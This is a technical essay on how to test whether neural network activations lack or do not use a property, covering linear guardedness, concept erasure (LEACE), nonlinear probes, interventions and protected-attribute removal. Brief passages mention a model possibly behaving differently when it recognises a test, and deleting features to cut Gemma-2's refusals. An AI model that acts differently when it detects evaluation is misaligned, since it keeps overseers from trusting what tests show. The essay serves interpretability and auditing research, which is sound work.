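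An equivalence test at each layer does not have this fault. To claim that the effect is below the margin everywhere, the tester must pass the test at every layer, and each test can use the ordinary 5% level with no correction. If the effect at any layer exceeds the margin, the chance of wrongly passing that layer is at most 5%, so the chance of passing them all is no higher. Passing at every layer requires a larger sample, however. Excluding 51% at all 32 layers, with an 80% chance of success when there is no signal, could take about 42,000 items if the layers were independent. The real number is lower because neighbouring layers have similar activations.

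A less demanding option is to use part of the data to choose a layer and test only that layer on the rest. Villuri and colleagues did this within each round of cross-validation, and for their smallest model they selected layer 18 in all 30 rounds. Such agreement is unlikely without a signal to guide the choice, because the choice is then close to random. A bound obtained in that case applies only to the chosen layer.

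## What a failed linear probe proves

Suppose a linear probe fails completely on a well-designed test, with sensible labels, a large sample and a positive control that passed. This establishes only that the average activation is the same whether or not the property is present. Everything else about the activations may differ. This follows from a theorem in *LEACE* (2023), a paper on *concept erasure*, which means editing activations so that a probe can no longer predict a chosen property from them.

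### Equal means

The theorem concerns predictors of the form b + Ma, where a is the vector of activations, M holds the probe's multipliers and b holds its constants. The predictor gives each class a score, and a loss function turns the scores and the true label into a penalty. A loss is convex if the penalty for the average of two predictions is never more than the average of their penalties. Squared error is convex, and so is log loss, the average surprise that most probes minimise.

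Write μ for the mean of all the activations. As long as that mean exists and every class has some probability, these conditions are equivalent:

- For every convex loss, no linear predictor does better than the best constant.
- Every class has the same mean activation, μ.
- Every activation has zero covariance with every class label.
- Every linear score has the same average in each class.

When they hold, the property is *linearly guarded*.

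It is easy to prove that equal means defeat every linear predictor. Take any predictor b + Ma and any convex loss L, and consider the prompts in one class z, whose mean activation is μ_z:

average of L(b + Ma, z) ≥ L(average of b + Ma, z) = L(b + Mμ_z, z) = L(b + Mμ, z)

The inequality is Jensen's, which extends the definition of convexity from two values to any number of values. The first equality holds because the predictor is linear, and the second because the class means are equal. Averaging over the classes shows that the predictor's loss is at least that of a constant predictor that outputs b + Mμ.

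For the converse, log loss alone is enough. If a constant is the best linear predictor, the slope of the loss with respect to every multiplier must be zero at that constant. For log loss, the slope for a class is proportional to the gap between its mean and the mean of the other classes, so there can be no gap. The link to covariance is a line of algebra. If Zⱼ is 1 for prompts in class j and 0 for the rest, then

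Cov(Aᵢ, Zⱼ) = P(Z = j) × (E[Aᵢ | Z = j] − E[Aᵢ])

A tester can therefore check linear guarding by comparing class means, without training a probe. For two equally common classes whose means differ by d, the best linear regression explains a share dᵀΣ⁻¹d/4 of the variance in the label, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. The tester needs fresh data to estimate this share, because even with no signal, a regression on 4,096 activations fitted to 40,000 prompts will appear to explain about 10% of the label variance in those prompts.

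### Four points that defeat a linear probe

A hypothetical model has only two activations, each +1 or −1, and the four combinations are equally likely. The property is whether the two activations have the same sign.

| a₁ | a₂ | Same sign? | a₁ × a₂ | a₁ + a₂ − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | yes | 1 | 1 |
| −1 | −1 | yes | 1 | −3 |
| 1 | −1 | no | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | 1 | no | −1 | −1 |

The two "yes" points average to (0, 0), and so do the two "no" points, so the property is linearly guarded. Yet multiplying the two activations together recovers it every time. The black and white labels in the Othello work had the same structure.

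The last column of the table is a linear score. A classifier that answers "yes" whenever this score is above zero is right about three of the four points, missing only (−1, −1). This is consistent with the theorem, which covers only convex losses. Accuracy isn't convex, because it counts all errors equally, however wrong the score is. Log loss grows with the size of the mistake, and the score is three units on the wrong side of zero at the missed point but only one unit on the right side at the others. A probe that uses this score as its log-odds has an average log loss of 1.44 bits, worse than the one bit it would get by always giving a probability of one half. Dividing the score by ten lowers the loss to 1.005 bits, and no scaling brings it below one.

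Ordinary probe training minimises log loss, so it settles on multipliers near zero and does not find the 75% line. Lee and Kondor (*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, 2026) ran this task with the two signs mixed into 64 activations. Their linear probes averaged 50.1% accuracy over five runs, while probes that could also use products of activations scored 100%.

### Accuracy needs its own test

The gap between loss and accuracy can be much wider than in the four-point example. Suppose an activation is always 0 when the property is absent. When the property is present, the activation is +1 in 99% of cases and −99 in the rest. The mean activation is zero with or without the property, so the property is linearly guarded, but on balanced data a threshold at 0.5 gives the right answer 99.5% of the time. The AUC here is 0.99, so measuring it would have revealed the property, though not in the four-point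 example, where the AUC is exactly 0.5 for every linear score.

The difference matters to anyone who makes decisions with a threshold. If the last column of the table were a bank's credit score, the "yes" and "no" groups would both average −1, as the theorem requires. But a bank that approved everyone above zero would approve half of the "yes" group and nobody in the "no" group.

A bound on accuracy does limit how differently decisions can treat two groups. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, showed that if the groups are equally common and no thresholded linear score identifies the group with accuracy above 50% + ε, then the approval rates under any such score differ by at most 2ε. This is because someone who guessed a person's group from the decision would be right 50% of the time plus half the difference in approval rates. In the four-point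 example, ε is 25 percentage points and the approval rates differ by 50, so the bound is tight.

The opposite mismatch is also possible. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that a probe can have perfect accuracy and a loss almost as high as that of guessing, if it always gives the right answer a probability barely above one half. A linear probe with unlimited multipliers could lower its loss by scaling up its scores, but heavy regularisation, which penalises large multipliers, would prevent this. A tester who reports only the loss could then miss a property that the probe predicts perfectly.

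If every linear classifier, at every threshold, were right exactly 50% of the time on balanced classes, every weighted sum of the activations would have the same distribution in both classes. By a classical theorem, the distributions of all these sums determine the joint distribution of the activations, so the activations would carry no information about the property.

But no finite experiment can establish exact equality, and near-equality proves much less. For example, we can extend the four points to 101 activations, each ±1, and take the property to be whether the number of −1s is even. No linear classifier exceeds 54% accuracy on this property, even though the activations determine it completely.

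### How linear erasure works

*LEACE* also gives a formula for editing activations so that their class means become equal:

r(a) = a − W⁺PW(a − μ)

It works in three steps:

1. *Whiten.* Subtract the mean and multiply by W, the inverse square root of the covariance matrix. In the new coordinates, the activations have equal variance in every direction and no correlation with one another.
2. *Project.* Find the directions in these coordinates that covary with the label. P is the projection that isolates the component along them, which is the part to remove. With two classes there is only one such direction.
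3. *Unwhiten.* Multiply that component by W⁺, which reverses W, and subtract the result from the original activations.

Of all the edits that equalise the means using a linear map plus a constant, this one makes the smallest average squared change. Setting every activation to zero would also equalise the means, but it would change the activations more.

An example from the paper's appendix shows what whitening contributes. Let u and v be independent and equally likely to be +1 or −1, let the activations be (u, u + v), and let the property be v. Deleting the second activation would remove the information about v, but the average squared change would be 2. LEACE instead replaces the second activation with u, giving (u, u), which reduces the average squared change to 1. The first activation carries no information about v, but LEACE can use it to reconstruct the part of the second that doesn't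 depend on v.

The formula leaves the four points unchanged because their covariance with the label is already zero, so P is zero and r(a) = a. An auditor could truthfully certify the output as linearly guarded, but anyone could still recover the label by multiplying the two activations. The guarantee is also exact only for the data used to compute the means and covariances. A new sample will have slightly different class means, and a different kind of prompt may have very different ones.

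### Leaks through a later classifier

Developers often erase a property and then train another classifier on the edited activations, for example to predict a person's profession after erasing gender. This classifier's output may still reveal gender. The data processing inequality does not rule this out, because it applies to mutual information, which linear guarding does not reduce to zero. The four points still carry a full bit about their label, and a later classifier's output may reveal up to the whole bit.

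Ravfogel and colleagues worked out when this happens for *log-linear* classifiers, which compute a linear score for each label and turn the scores into probabilities. They proved that a classifier with two labels cannot leak the property, under these assumptions:

- The property has two values, and the classifier chooses its label by thresholding a linear score.
- No activation vector lies exactly on the threshold.
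- The probe family consists of thresholded linear scores that can report only two levels of confidence, such as 75% and 25%.
- That same family can learn less than ε bits about the property from the activations.

A probe that receives the classifier's two-valued label can only follow it, reverse it or ignore it. In each case, a single thresholded score on the activations could have produced the same answer, so the family can also learn less than ε bits from the label.

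The last assumption is strong, and the four points do not satisfy it, because a thresholded line classifies three of them correctly. Consider a two-label classifier that answers "1" only at (1, 1). It answers "1" a quarter of the time, and the signs are then certainly the same. When it answers "0", the chance that they are the same is one third. On average, the answer reduces the uncertainty about whether the signs are the same from 1 bit to 0.69 bits, so it provides 0.31 bits of information. Linear guarding in the sense of equal means is therefore not enough for the two-label guarantee.

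With four labels, the classifier can reveal everything. Give it these scores:

a₁ + a₂, −a₁ + a₂, −a₁ − a₂, a₁ − a₂

The highest score identifies which of the four points the activations are at. The first and third labels mean "same sign" and the other two mean "different signs", so someone who sees only the label learns the full bit.

The scores themselves remain guarded, since each is linear and averages zero in both classes. Comparing them leaks the property because comparison is not a linear operation. The probabilities leak it too. They are usually computed with the *softmax*, which exponentiates each score and divides by the sum of the exponentials. The first and third probabilities add to 0.79 when the signs are the same and 0.21 when they differ, so even a linear probe on the probabilities can recover the property.

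The general version assumes that flat boundaries divide the activation space into K regions, each containing only one value of the property. Some softmax classifier with K labels then reveals almost the entire bit. This proves that such a classifier exists, but ordinary training might never produce it.

The experiments fit that reading. Ravfogel and colleagues took short biographies labelled with gender and profession, computed BERT's final vector for each, and applied RLACE, an earlier linear erasure method. Linear probes for gender then scored at most two percentage points above always guessing the more common answer. Across 15 pairs of professions, classifiers trained to tell the two apart leaked little about gender on average. But when they trained a softmax classifier to leak gender, four to eight output labels were enough to recover it perfectly.

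A softmax classifier followed by a probe that reads its labels amounts to a neural network with one small hidden layer, here with four to eight units. A probe only slightly stronger than a linear one could therefore recover the erased property. The result is also relevant to language models, which end in a softmax over their vocabulary. Computing the scores in that last step is linear, but choosing a word requires comparing them, which is not. Earlier work was therefore wrong to treat the whole step as linear when it argued that the step could not recover a linearly erased property.

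### Other forms that leave the means equal

In the four points, the property depends on the relation between two activations, neither of which is informative alone. A property can also be encoded in the magnitude of a single activation. Suppose a model reads product reviews, and one activation is positive for favourable reviews and negative for hostile ones, with a magnitude of 3 if the review is strongly worded and 1 if it is mild. A linear probe on this activation can easily detect the reviewer's opinion but not how strongly the review is worded, because strong and mild reviews both average zero. Squaring the activation separates them, since it gives 9 for strong reviews and 1 for mild ones.

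A property can also change how much an activation varies. Suppose the activation follows a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 1 when the property is absent and 2 when it is present. Values far from zero then suggest that the property is present. The two curves overlap, so even the best possible probe is right only about 66% of the time on balanced data. A nonlinear probe's low score may therefore be the highest possible, and a linear probe would still detect nothing in this example.

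Curved arrangements can be even harder to separate. One class might form a ring around the other, so that distance from the centre separates them, or the classes might alternate around a circle. The four points (±1, ±1) are the smallest example of the alternating pattern. Lee and Kondor extended it to 2N evenly spaced points, for N from 2 to 8, and fitted *polynomial* probes, which can use products of activations. A probe's degree is the maximum number of factors in each product. For every N, probes of degree N − 1 were at chance and could not fit even the 2N training points, while probes of degree N classified 98.5% to 99.5% of new points correctly.

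### What a failed nonlinear probe adds

A quadratic probe is a linear probe whose inputs also include the square of every activation and the product of every pair. The theorem about equal means therefore applies to this longer list of inputs. A quadratic probe fails completely if and only if the average of every input on the list is the same for each class, which means the classes have the same means and covariances. Each further degree adds another set of averages, or *moments*, that must match.

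| What fails completely | What the classes must share | Simplest case here that it still misses |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | means | 4 alternating points on a circle |
| Quadratic probe | means and covariances | 6 alternating points |
| Polynomial probe of degree k | all moments up to order k | 2(k + 1) alternating points |
| Every thresholded line, at exactly 50% on balanced classes | the whole distribution | none |

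The first three rows assume a convex loss and unlimited data. With limited data, a failed nonlinear probe proves less, and the larger the family, the less it proves. Xu and colleagues bounded the gap between a family's true usable information Iᵥ and the estimate Îᵥ that comes from fitting N samples. With probability at least 1 − 2δ,

|Iᵥ − Îᵥ| ≤ 4R + 2B√(2 ln(1/δ) / N)

B is a limit on the size of the probes' log-probabilities. R is the family's Rademacher complexity, which measures how well its log-probabilities can match random signs attached to the N samples. Adding the right-hand side to the estimate gives an upper limit on the usable information. If the family is rich enough to fit almost any labels, R is so large that this limit exceeds the entropy of the property and doesn't rule out any possible amount of usable information.

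A full quadratic probe on the 4,096 activations of Llama-3.1-8B has about 8.4 million adjustable numbers, too many for a few thousand labelled prompts to determine. Computing power is also a limit. Lee and Kondor fitted full quadratic probes to Pythia, a family of small open language models. The fit took 44 minutes for the smallest model, which has 512 activations per layer, but did not finish within their resources for the model with 768. A common shortcut keeps only the 64 directions in which the activations vary most. On the largest model they tried, a quadratic probe limited to those directions told singular from plural with 85.5% accuracy, compared with 92.9% for a linear probe on all the activations, so the discarded directions evidently carried some of the information that distinguishes singular from plural.

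In their experiment on grammatical agreement, a probe from a larger family did worse than one from a smaller family contained within it. The task was to predict whether a subject and a verb agreed in number, using 60 scores from linear probes on the two words. Agreement depends on a product, as in the four-point example. On the largest Pythia model they tested, a linear probe on the scores had an AUC of 0.755 and a full quadratic probe had 0.872. A restricted quadratic probe, limited to one product of two weighted sums, reached 0.955. The full quadratic family includes every such restricted probe, so the best full quadratic probe must be at least as good. The fitted one was worse because it had to learn roughly 1,900 parameters instead of 184 and overfitted, with an AUC of at least 0.995 on its training data. A tester who tried only linear and full quadratic probes would have understated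 how readable agreement was.

A strong probe can also succeed by computing the property itself from other features the model represents. Lee and Kondor gave two Pythia models sentences such as "A is true. B is false. C is true." and tested whether polynomial probes could recover the parity of the three facts, meaning whether an odd number were true. The probes took linear scores for A, B and C as input. At all twelve layers tested, degree-1 probes did no better than chance, degree-2 probes had an AUC of at most 0.68, and degree-3 probes reached at least 0.999. The models clearly represented the three facts, but the degree-3 probes combined them, so the result doesn't show whether either model computed the parity.

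### Choosing nonlinear families on principle

Researchers usually pick nonlinear probes by habit, with a hidden layer of some convenient size or a favourite list of products, and the choice can decide whether the probe succeeds. Rotating the four points by 45 degrees, to (±√2, 0) and (0, ±√2), preserves the information but changes which probes can read it. A probe that can use only the product of the two activations succeeds on the original points but fails on the rotated ones, where the product is always zero. A probe that can use only squares fails on the original points, where every square is 1, but succeeds on the rotated ones.

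Lee and Kondor propose a way to rule out such accidents. They consider two models that give identical scores to every possible output. If each model's final activations span all their dimensions, and the last layer's multipliers lose none of those dimensions, then the two sets of activations differ only by an *affine* change of coordinates (some combination of rotating, stretching, skewing and shifting). The models' behaviour gives no reason to prefer either set of coordinates. They conclude that a probe family should be stable under affine changes, meaning that if it contains a probe for one set of activations, it also contains the equivalent probe for the other.

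They also require the family to be simple, meaning that it must be a vector space of finite dimension, so every probe in it is a weighted sum of a fixed, finite list of continuous functions. Together the two requirements leave only the polynomials up to some fixed degree, apart from the trivial family whose only probe always outputs zero. Linear probes are the first step in this hierarchy, quadratic probes the second, and so on.

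The reason is roughly that the functions in a finite-dimensional family that is stable under shifts must be built from polynomials, exponentials and waves. Stretching the coordinates turns eˣ into e²ˣ, e³ˣ and so on, and no finite list can generate all of these. The same argument rules out waves. Polynomials remain because stretching one gives another polynomial of the same degree.

To test this stability, the researchers fitted two quadratic probes to artificial data and then changed the coordinates. They could rewrite the full quadratic probe so that its predictions matched the old ones to within rounding error. They could not do this for the other probe, which was restricted to 50 chosen products, and its predictions became far worse than always guessing the average.

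The proposal is useful in a test for absence mainly because it excludes probe families that might fail only because of the choice of coordinates. It gives less reason to exclude small neural networks. Networks with one hidden layer of fixed width are also stable under affine changes, because the first layer can absorb them. The theorem excludes these networks only because adding two of them generally requires a wider one, so they do not form a vector space. The restricted probe that did best on grammatical agreement also fails this requirement, since the sum of two single products is usually not a single product. Lee and Kondor want probes kept simple to support claims that a model represents something, but a test for absence should include neural networks as well as polynomials.

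The symmetry is exact only at the final layer, and the researchers acknowledge that earlier layers may have different or only approximate symmetries. The hierarchy also doesn't determine the degree at which to stop, since for any degree there is a circle of alternating points that requires the next one. The stopping point depends on which readers the claim covers. If they include the model's later layers, a quadratic probe may be much weaker than those layers. No feasible family of probes covers every case, because activations could in principle hold a property in encrypted form, as *LEACE* notes.

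## Testing whether the model uses what the probe missed

Many practical claims are about whether a model uses a property, not whether the property is absent from its activations. A bank's regulator wants to know whether race affects loan decisions, and a safety laboratory wants to know whether recognising a test changed a model's behaviour. Testing such claims takes an *intervention*, in which the researcher changes the activations while the model runs and compares the output with and without the change. The researcher can remove a property, add it, or swap activations between two prompts.

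### Removing a property and watching the output

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used removal to find out which grammatical properties BERT needs in order to predict words. Their method has four steps:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property from the activations.
2. Delete the directions that the probe uses, leaving everything at right angles to them.
3. Train a new probe on what is left and repeat, until probes score no more than a point above always guessing the most common answer.
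4. Pass the edited activations to the rest of the model and see how its predictions change.

Since any large deletion may harm a model, they also deleted the same number of random directions as a control.

| Property | Directions deleted, of 768 | Probe accuracy (most common answer) | Word accuracy, unedited | Property deleted | Random directions deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0% (11.4%) | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
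| Part of speech | 264 | 92.3% (31.8%) | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 133 | 93.5% (86.1%) | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% (58.5%) | 94.0% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Deleting part-of-speech information lowered BERT's accuracy by 32 points, while deleting random directions lowered it by about 4, which is good evidence that BERT uses the information. Probes could also detect where phrases end, but deleting that information did no harm. Deleting grammatical relations lowered accuracy to 7.1%, but this is weaker evidence than the size of the drop suggests, because the deletion removed almost all of BERT's 768 dimensions, and deleting as many random directions was nearly as harmful.

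Across six properties, Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between how accurately a probe predicted a property and how much deleting that property hurt the model's performance. Six properties are too few to rule out a strong correlation, but the result for phrase endings is enough to show that high probe accuracy does not guarantee that the model uses the property.

### What an unchanged output leaves open

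The test inputs may not require the property. In the experiments above, the input included the word BERT had to predict, so BERT could predict it with little use of the surrounding phrase. During BERT's training, a mask hides that word. When Elazar and colleagues repeated the test with masks, deleting the ends of phrases lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while random deletions lowered it only to 57.3%. The effect is small, but it limits the conclusion that BERT does not use the ends of phrases to unmasked sentences at most.

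The removal may also have failed. Researchers often delete only the direction that a probe has found, and *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) showed that this can leave the property fully readable. Jiang trained small networks on tasks that require a running record, such as whether a string of bits has so far contained an odd number of ones (its parity). After the deletion, a new probe read parity from one network with 98.8% accuracy, compared with 98.7% before. This can happen if two activations both hold the answer and the probe reads the first, because deleting the first leaves a perfect copy in the second.

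This error can reverse the conclusion about whether a model uses the information. When Jiang deleted one direction from networks trained on parity and on composing permutations, they lost at most 4.9% of their accuracy, so they seemed to make little use of what the probe had found. Jiang then kept deleting directions until new probes did no better than chance or 100 of the layer's 128 directions were gone. In nine of ten combinations of task and architecture, the networks lost 78% to 98% of their accuracy above chance. They lost at most 3.9% when Jiang deleted the same number of random directions.

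Training a new probe after each removal takes little compute and can reveal whether the concept is still readable. The same doubt applies to a result in *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026), a study of robot-control models. Deleting internal features that matched a concept left a robot's success rate unchanged at 93%, while deleting features that tracked its movements cut the rate by 14 points. The unchanged rate does not show that the model ignores the concept unless the deletion had made the concept unreadable.

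In one training run of the tenth combination in Jiang's experiments, 23 deletions brought a new probe's accuracy down to 51.4%, about chance, but the network still solved the task. Linear deletion leaves nonlinear traces, so the network may have used parity in a form that the probes could not detect. This is a single run, but it looks like the converse of the phrase-ending case in BERT, with the network using a property that no linear probe can find.

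Even when the output changes, the scoring may miss it. In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026), deleting 250 features from Google's Gemma-2-9B cut its refusals of questions about itself from 100% to 35%, as measured by a classifier that looks for refusal phrases. A language model that judged the same answers found that formal refusals had fallen from 65% to 40% while polite deflections had risen from 35% to 50%. The model disclosed little more than before, so an auditor who scored only disclosure would have reported almost no effect.

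When part of a model is removed, another part may also take over its function. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length account of deep learning theory, notes that a feature can be necessary on one range of inputs while other features compensate for its loss on another. A later layer can also make an erased property linearly readable again, using nonlinear traces that the eraser left behind.

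### Erasing a concept at every layer

*Concept scrubbing*, introduced in *LEACE*, addresses compensation by erasing the property at every layer. Repeated deletion is too destructive for this. On BERT, 20 rounds of it removed 360 dimensions and still left part of speech partly readable, whereas the LEACE formula removed it completely by giving up 17. Scrubbing applies the formula to one layer after another:

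1. Compute an eraser from the activations that enter the first layer, and apply it.
2. Run the layer on the edited activations.
3. Compute a new eraser from the result, apply it, and continue to the last layer.

The order in which the erasers are computed and applied matters because each edit changes the means and covariances of the activations in later layers. Erasers computed in advance from the unedited model might therefore leave the property readable.

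The researchers scrubbed part-of-speech information from two families of language models and measured the models' average prediction loss in bits per byte of text. SAL is an earlier erasure method that does not adjust for correlations between activations.

| Model | Unedited | Random erasure | LEACE | SAL | Token frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
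| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

Erasing part of speech did a great deal of harm and random erasure did almost none, so the researchers concluded that the models rely heavily on part of speech. They also noted that using SAL alone would have led them to overestimate the effect, because SAL destroys more of the other information in the activations.

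The LEACE figures may be overestimates too. The last column gives the surprise of a predictor that uses only the frequency of each token, not its context. Scrubbed Pythia 12B did worse than this predictor. Losing part of speech alone should not make a model worse than one that ignores context, so some of the increase in surprise is probably due to other damage from the scrubbing.

### Telling use from damage

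Deleting random directions controls for the number of directions removed, but not for the size of the edit. Activations often vary far more along a probe's direction than along a random one, so deleting the probe's direction changes them more. Jiang therefore added a control that deleted random directions with nearly the same variance as the probe's. These deletions removed at most 0.4% of above-chance accuracy in any of 32 cases, so the size of the edit does not explain the harm where deleting the probe's direction did any.

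The same comparison can show that a null result is meaningless. In a pretrained Mamba, a language model built without attention, the probe's direction for parity carried no more variance than a random one. Deleting that direction reduced the model's accuracy by 0.02%, which doesn't show whether the model uses parity. Deleting 256 directions removed 89% of its accuracy above chance.

Neither control detects the loss of a different property that shares the deleted directions. To check for this, Elazar and colleagues attached a code for the correct label to each edited vector and retrained the part of the model that came after it. With part of speech restored, word accuracy rose from 61.9% to 97.3%, slightly above the original because of the extra training and information. With grammatical relations restored, it reached only 73.8%, so deleting them had also destroyed other information.

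Collateral damage can also mislead researchers about where a model uses a property. *LEACE* reran the part-of-speech experiment on single layers of BERT. Repeated deletion had its largest effect at layer 6, but the gentler LEACE edit had its largest effect at layer 11.

### Adding a direction

Steering adds a property instead of removing it. The usual method is to subtract the average activation without the property from the average activation with it, multiply the difference by a chosen strength, and add the result to the activations on other prompts. If the expected behaviour appears, the added direction is *sufficient* to produce it in that setting. Removal tests whether something is *necessary*. Steering is less relevant here because a claim that the model does not use a property is mainly a claim that the property is not necessary.

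A direction can be useful for detecting and steering a behaviour even if deleting it does not suppress the behaviour. In 2026 tests on Gemma-2, the difference between the average activations for two groups of prompts detected refusal with an AUC of at least 0.91, and steering with it changed how often the model refused. But deleting it raised the refusal rate by 3 percentage points, because this direction mixed refusal with another way in which the prompts varied. After a correction for the largest source of variation within each group, deleting the new direction lowered the refusal rate by 17 points. Someone who deleted only the uncorrected direction could have wrongly concluded that refusal in Gemma-2 did not depend on any linear direction.

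Failed steering is weak evidence that a model does not represent a concept. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) describes concepts that were present in the activations but did not respond to steering. The effect of an added vector depends roughly on how the model's last step converts the vector into token scores, and the directions for these concepts barely affected those scores. Steering worked only at late layers, such as layer 22 in a Gemma model.

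### When a linear probe has found nothing

These methods all need a direction to delete or add, and a linear probe that fails completely does not supply one. The class means are equal, so the steering vector is zero and LEACE leaves the activations unchanged. Repeated deletion has no first direction to delete. A later layer may still be able to read what a linear probe misses, as with the four points. Elazar and colleagues considered removal unnecessary in this case because they held that a model cannot use information that a probe cannot predict, but that does not hold for linear probes.

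Swapping activations avoids this difficulty because the tester does not need to know how the model encodes the property. The tester runs two prompts that differ in the property, copies the whole activation vector at one layer and position from the first run into the second, and lets the second run continue. If the output moves towards that of the first prompt, something in the vector affects the output. In Jiang's test at layer 22 of the 24-layer Mamba model, the swap restored 97.5% of the difference in output scores on parity, although deleting single directions there had no clear effect.

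Swapping the activation at one position can miss a property that the model also reads from another position. Swapping at all positions avoids this, but it is the same as running the other prompt. The broadest test of use therefore needs no access to the activations. The tester changes the property in the input and compares the outputs, as in outcome tests of hiring decisions. If the output stays the same, the model did not depend on the property for that pair of prompts. A changed output is harder to interpret because the prompts may differ in other ways, and the swapped vector also carries all of those differences.

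### The non-linear representation dilemma

To isolate one property, the tester must swap only the part of the vector that holds it. For example, adding 27 and 64 requires carrying a one, but adding 18 and 11 does not. If a model stores the carry separately, copying only the carry from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 91 to 81.

*Distributed alignment search* is a way to look for a part of the model's activations that acts as a variable in a hypothesised algorithm. It uses an *alignment map*, a reversible function that converts the activations into new coordinates. The tester swaps some of these coordinates between two runs of the model and converts the result back into activations. Training adjusts the map until the model's answers match those the algorithm would give if the variable's value were swapped in the same way. If no map achieves this, the tester may want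 to conclude that the model does not use the variable.

Whether any map succeeds depends on which maps the tester allows. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if there is no limit on the map, any algorithm for a task can be matched to any network that solves the task. They assume that:

- the possible inputs are countable, as texts are;
- the network is injective at every layer;
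- some setting of each layer's activations leads to every possible output;
- the network is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order.

The map in the proof is roughly a lookup table. Every input has its own activations, so the map can identify the input and compute the variable's value from it. After the swap, the reverse map can select activations that produce whatever output the algorithm requires. Injectivity therefore makes "no use" almost always false when the maps are unrestricted, just as it makes "no information" almost always false.

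The experiments went further than the theorem, which covers only networks that can do the task. Sutter and colleagues used sentences in which two people find something and one gives it to the other, and the model must supply the recipient's name. Nonlinear maps achieved a perfect score even on Pythia models with random weights. These models had learned nothing, so the maps were doing the computation that the tester meant to attribute to the model.

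They call the resulting problem the *non-linear representation dilemma*. Linear maps may miss a variable that the model encodes nonlinearly, but unrestricted maps find every variable in every network. A claim that a model does not use some part of a computation must therefore specify a family of maps, just as a claim that it lacks access must specify a family of probes.

### Replies to the dilemma

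One reply is to require the map to work on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues' maps failed on names that had not appeared in training. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give a reason to take such failures seriously. They accept that even a contrived map shows that a network implements an algorithm in a minimal sense, because the map gives control over the output. But they expect a good explanation to also predict behaviour in new cases. For example, if a child can judge whether two shapes or two faces match because the child has a general idea of sameness, the child should also be able to judge whether two arrows match.

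This requirement makes it harder to refute a claim of non-use with a contrived map, but it does not specify how new the inputs must be. The same maps had succeeded on unseen sentences that contained familiar names.

Another reply is to allow only linear maps. In a Pythia model with 410 million weights, the success of linear maps roughly followed the model's own progress on the task, whereas the most complex maps scored almost perfectly throughout training. This restriction is risky if models often encode variables nonlinearly. Geiger and colleagues knew of no pretrained large language model that did so for a variable with a demonstrated causal role, but Sutter and colleagues cite what they consider strong evidence that neural networks encode some concepts nonlinearly. If they are right, a linear search, like a linear probe, could miss a variable that the model represents.

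Linear maps can also find connections that the model does not make. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao et al., 2026) describes a model in which one direction separates sentences about men from sentences about women, and an unrelated direction controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. A linear map can combine the two into a single coordinate. Swapping that coordinate makes the subject's gender appear to control the verb, although the model never connects them. The researchers found such a map for Pythia-1B and called the result a *parasite feature*.

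A narrower family of maps might exclude some of these parasite features. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), for example, uses linear maps that cannot lengthen a vector, whereas the general construction of parasite features relies on lengthening one. But Sutter and colleagues also proved that rotations, which preserve length, can produce parasite features under stricter conditions.

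Another check is to delete directions from the model's activations. In Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers found a map that let them control the carry in two-digit sums. Deleting the two directions it used lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting random pairs of directions gave 99.12% on average. The model hardly needed the two directions to get the answer right, even though they were sufficient to change it, but the researchers acknowledge that the model may have compensated for the deletion. The carry may also have remained readable elsewhere in the activations, so the result counts against this particular map but does not show that the model adds without a carry.

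## Judging whether a protected attribute has been removed

An organisation that claims to have removed race or sex from a model's activations is often about to share those activations. A hospital, for example, may share an image model's activations for its X-rays rather than the X-rays themselves, because the activations take up less space and are easier to train on. The recipients will train their own classifiers on the activations, and some may try to recover the attribute. The claim therefore has to hold for classifiers that nobody has built yet, and a single probe's failure to recover the attribute can't establish that.

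### A defeated adversary and a fresh one

One early approach was *adversarial training*, in which the model learns its task while also learning to defeat a second network that tries to read the attribute. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, showed why the second network's failure proves little. Their encoder turned each tweet into a vector, from which a classifier predicted whether the tweet was happy or sad. An adversary tried to predict the author's race from the same vector, and training pushed the encoder to make it fail. Half the tweets came from each group, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. (The race labels were themselves estimates, based on the author's location and wording.)

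After 50 rounds of training, the adversary's accuracy was 49.0%. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier, or *attacker*, with the same architecture on the same tweets. The attacker reached 56.0%, and 59.7% on tweets that the encoder had never seen. Without adversarial training, an attacker had reached 64.5%, so the method had removed some of the information about race, but much less than one would infer from the adversary's accuracy. The pattern was the same for three other combinations of task and attribute, where attackers reached 57.3% to 63.1%.

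A likely reason is that the adversary trains against an encoder that changes at every step, while the attacker trains on a fixed one. Stronger adversaries helped only a little. Using five at once lowered the attacker's accuracy to 54.8%, and with ten the encoder could no longer learn its main task. Elazar and Goldberg concluded that developers should ignore the adversary's score and train a separate attacker afterwards, preferably on new data.

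### What linear erasure leaves behind

LEACE, a linear erasure method that makes the average activation the same for every group, avoids this contest because it has an exact formula. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how much information about an erased attribute other methods could still recover. They computed activations from celebrity photographs with four image models. For each of 85 pairs of labelled attributes, they erased one, such as high cheekbones, while trying to preserve the other, such as smiling.

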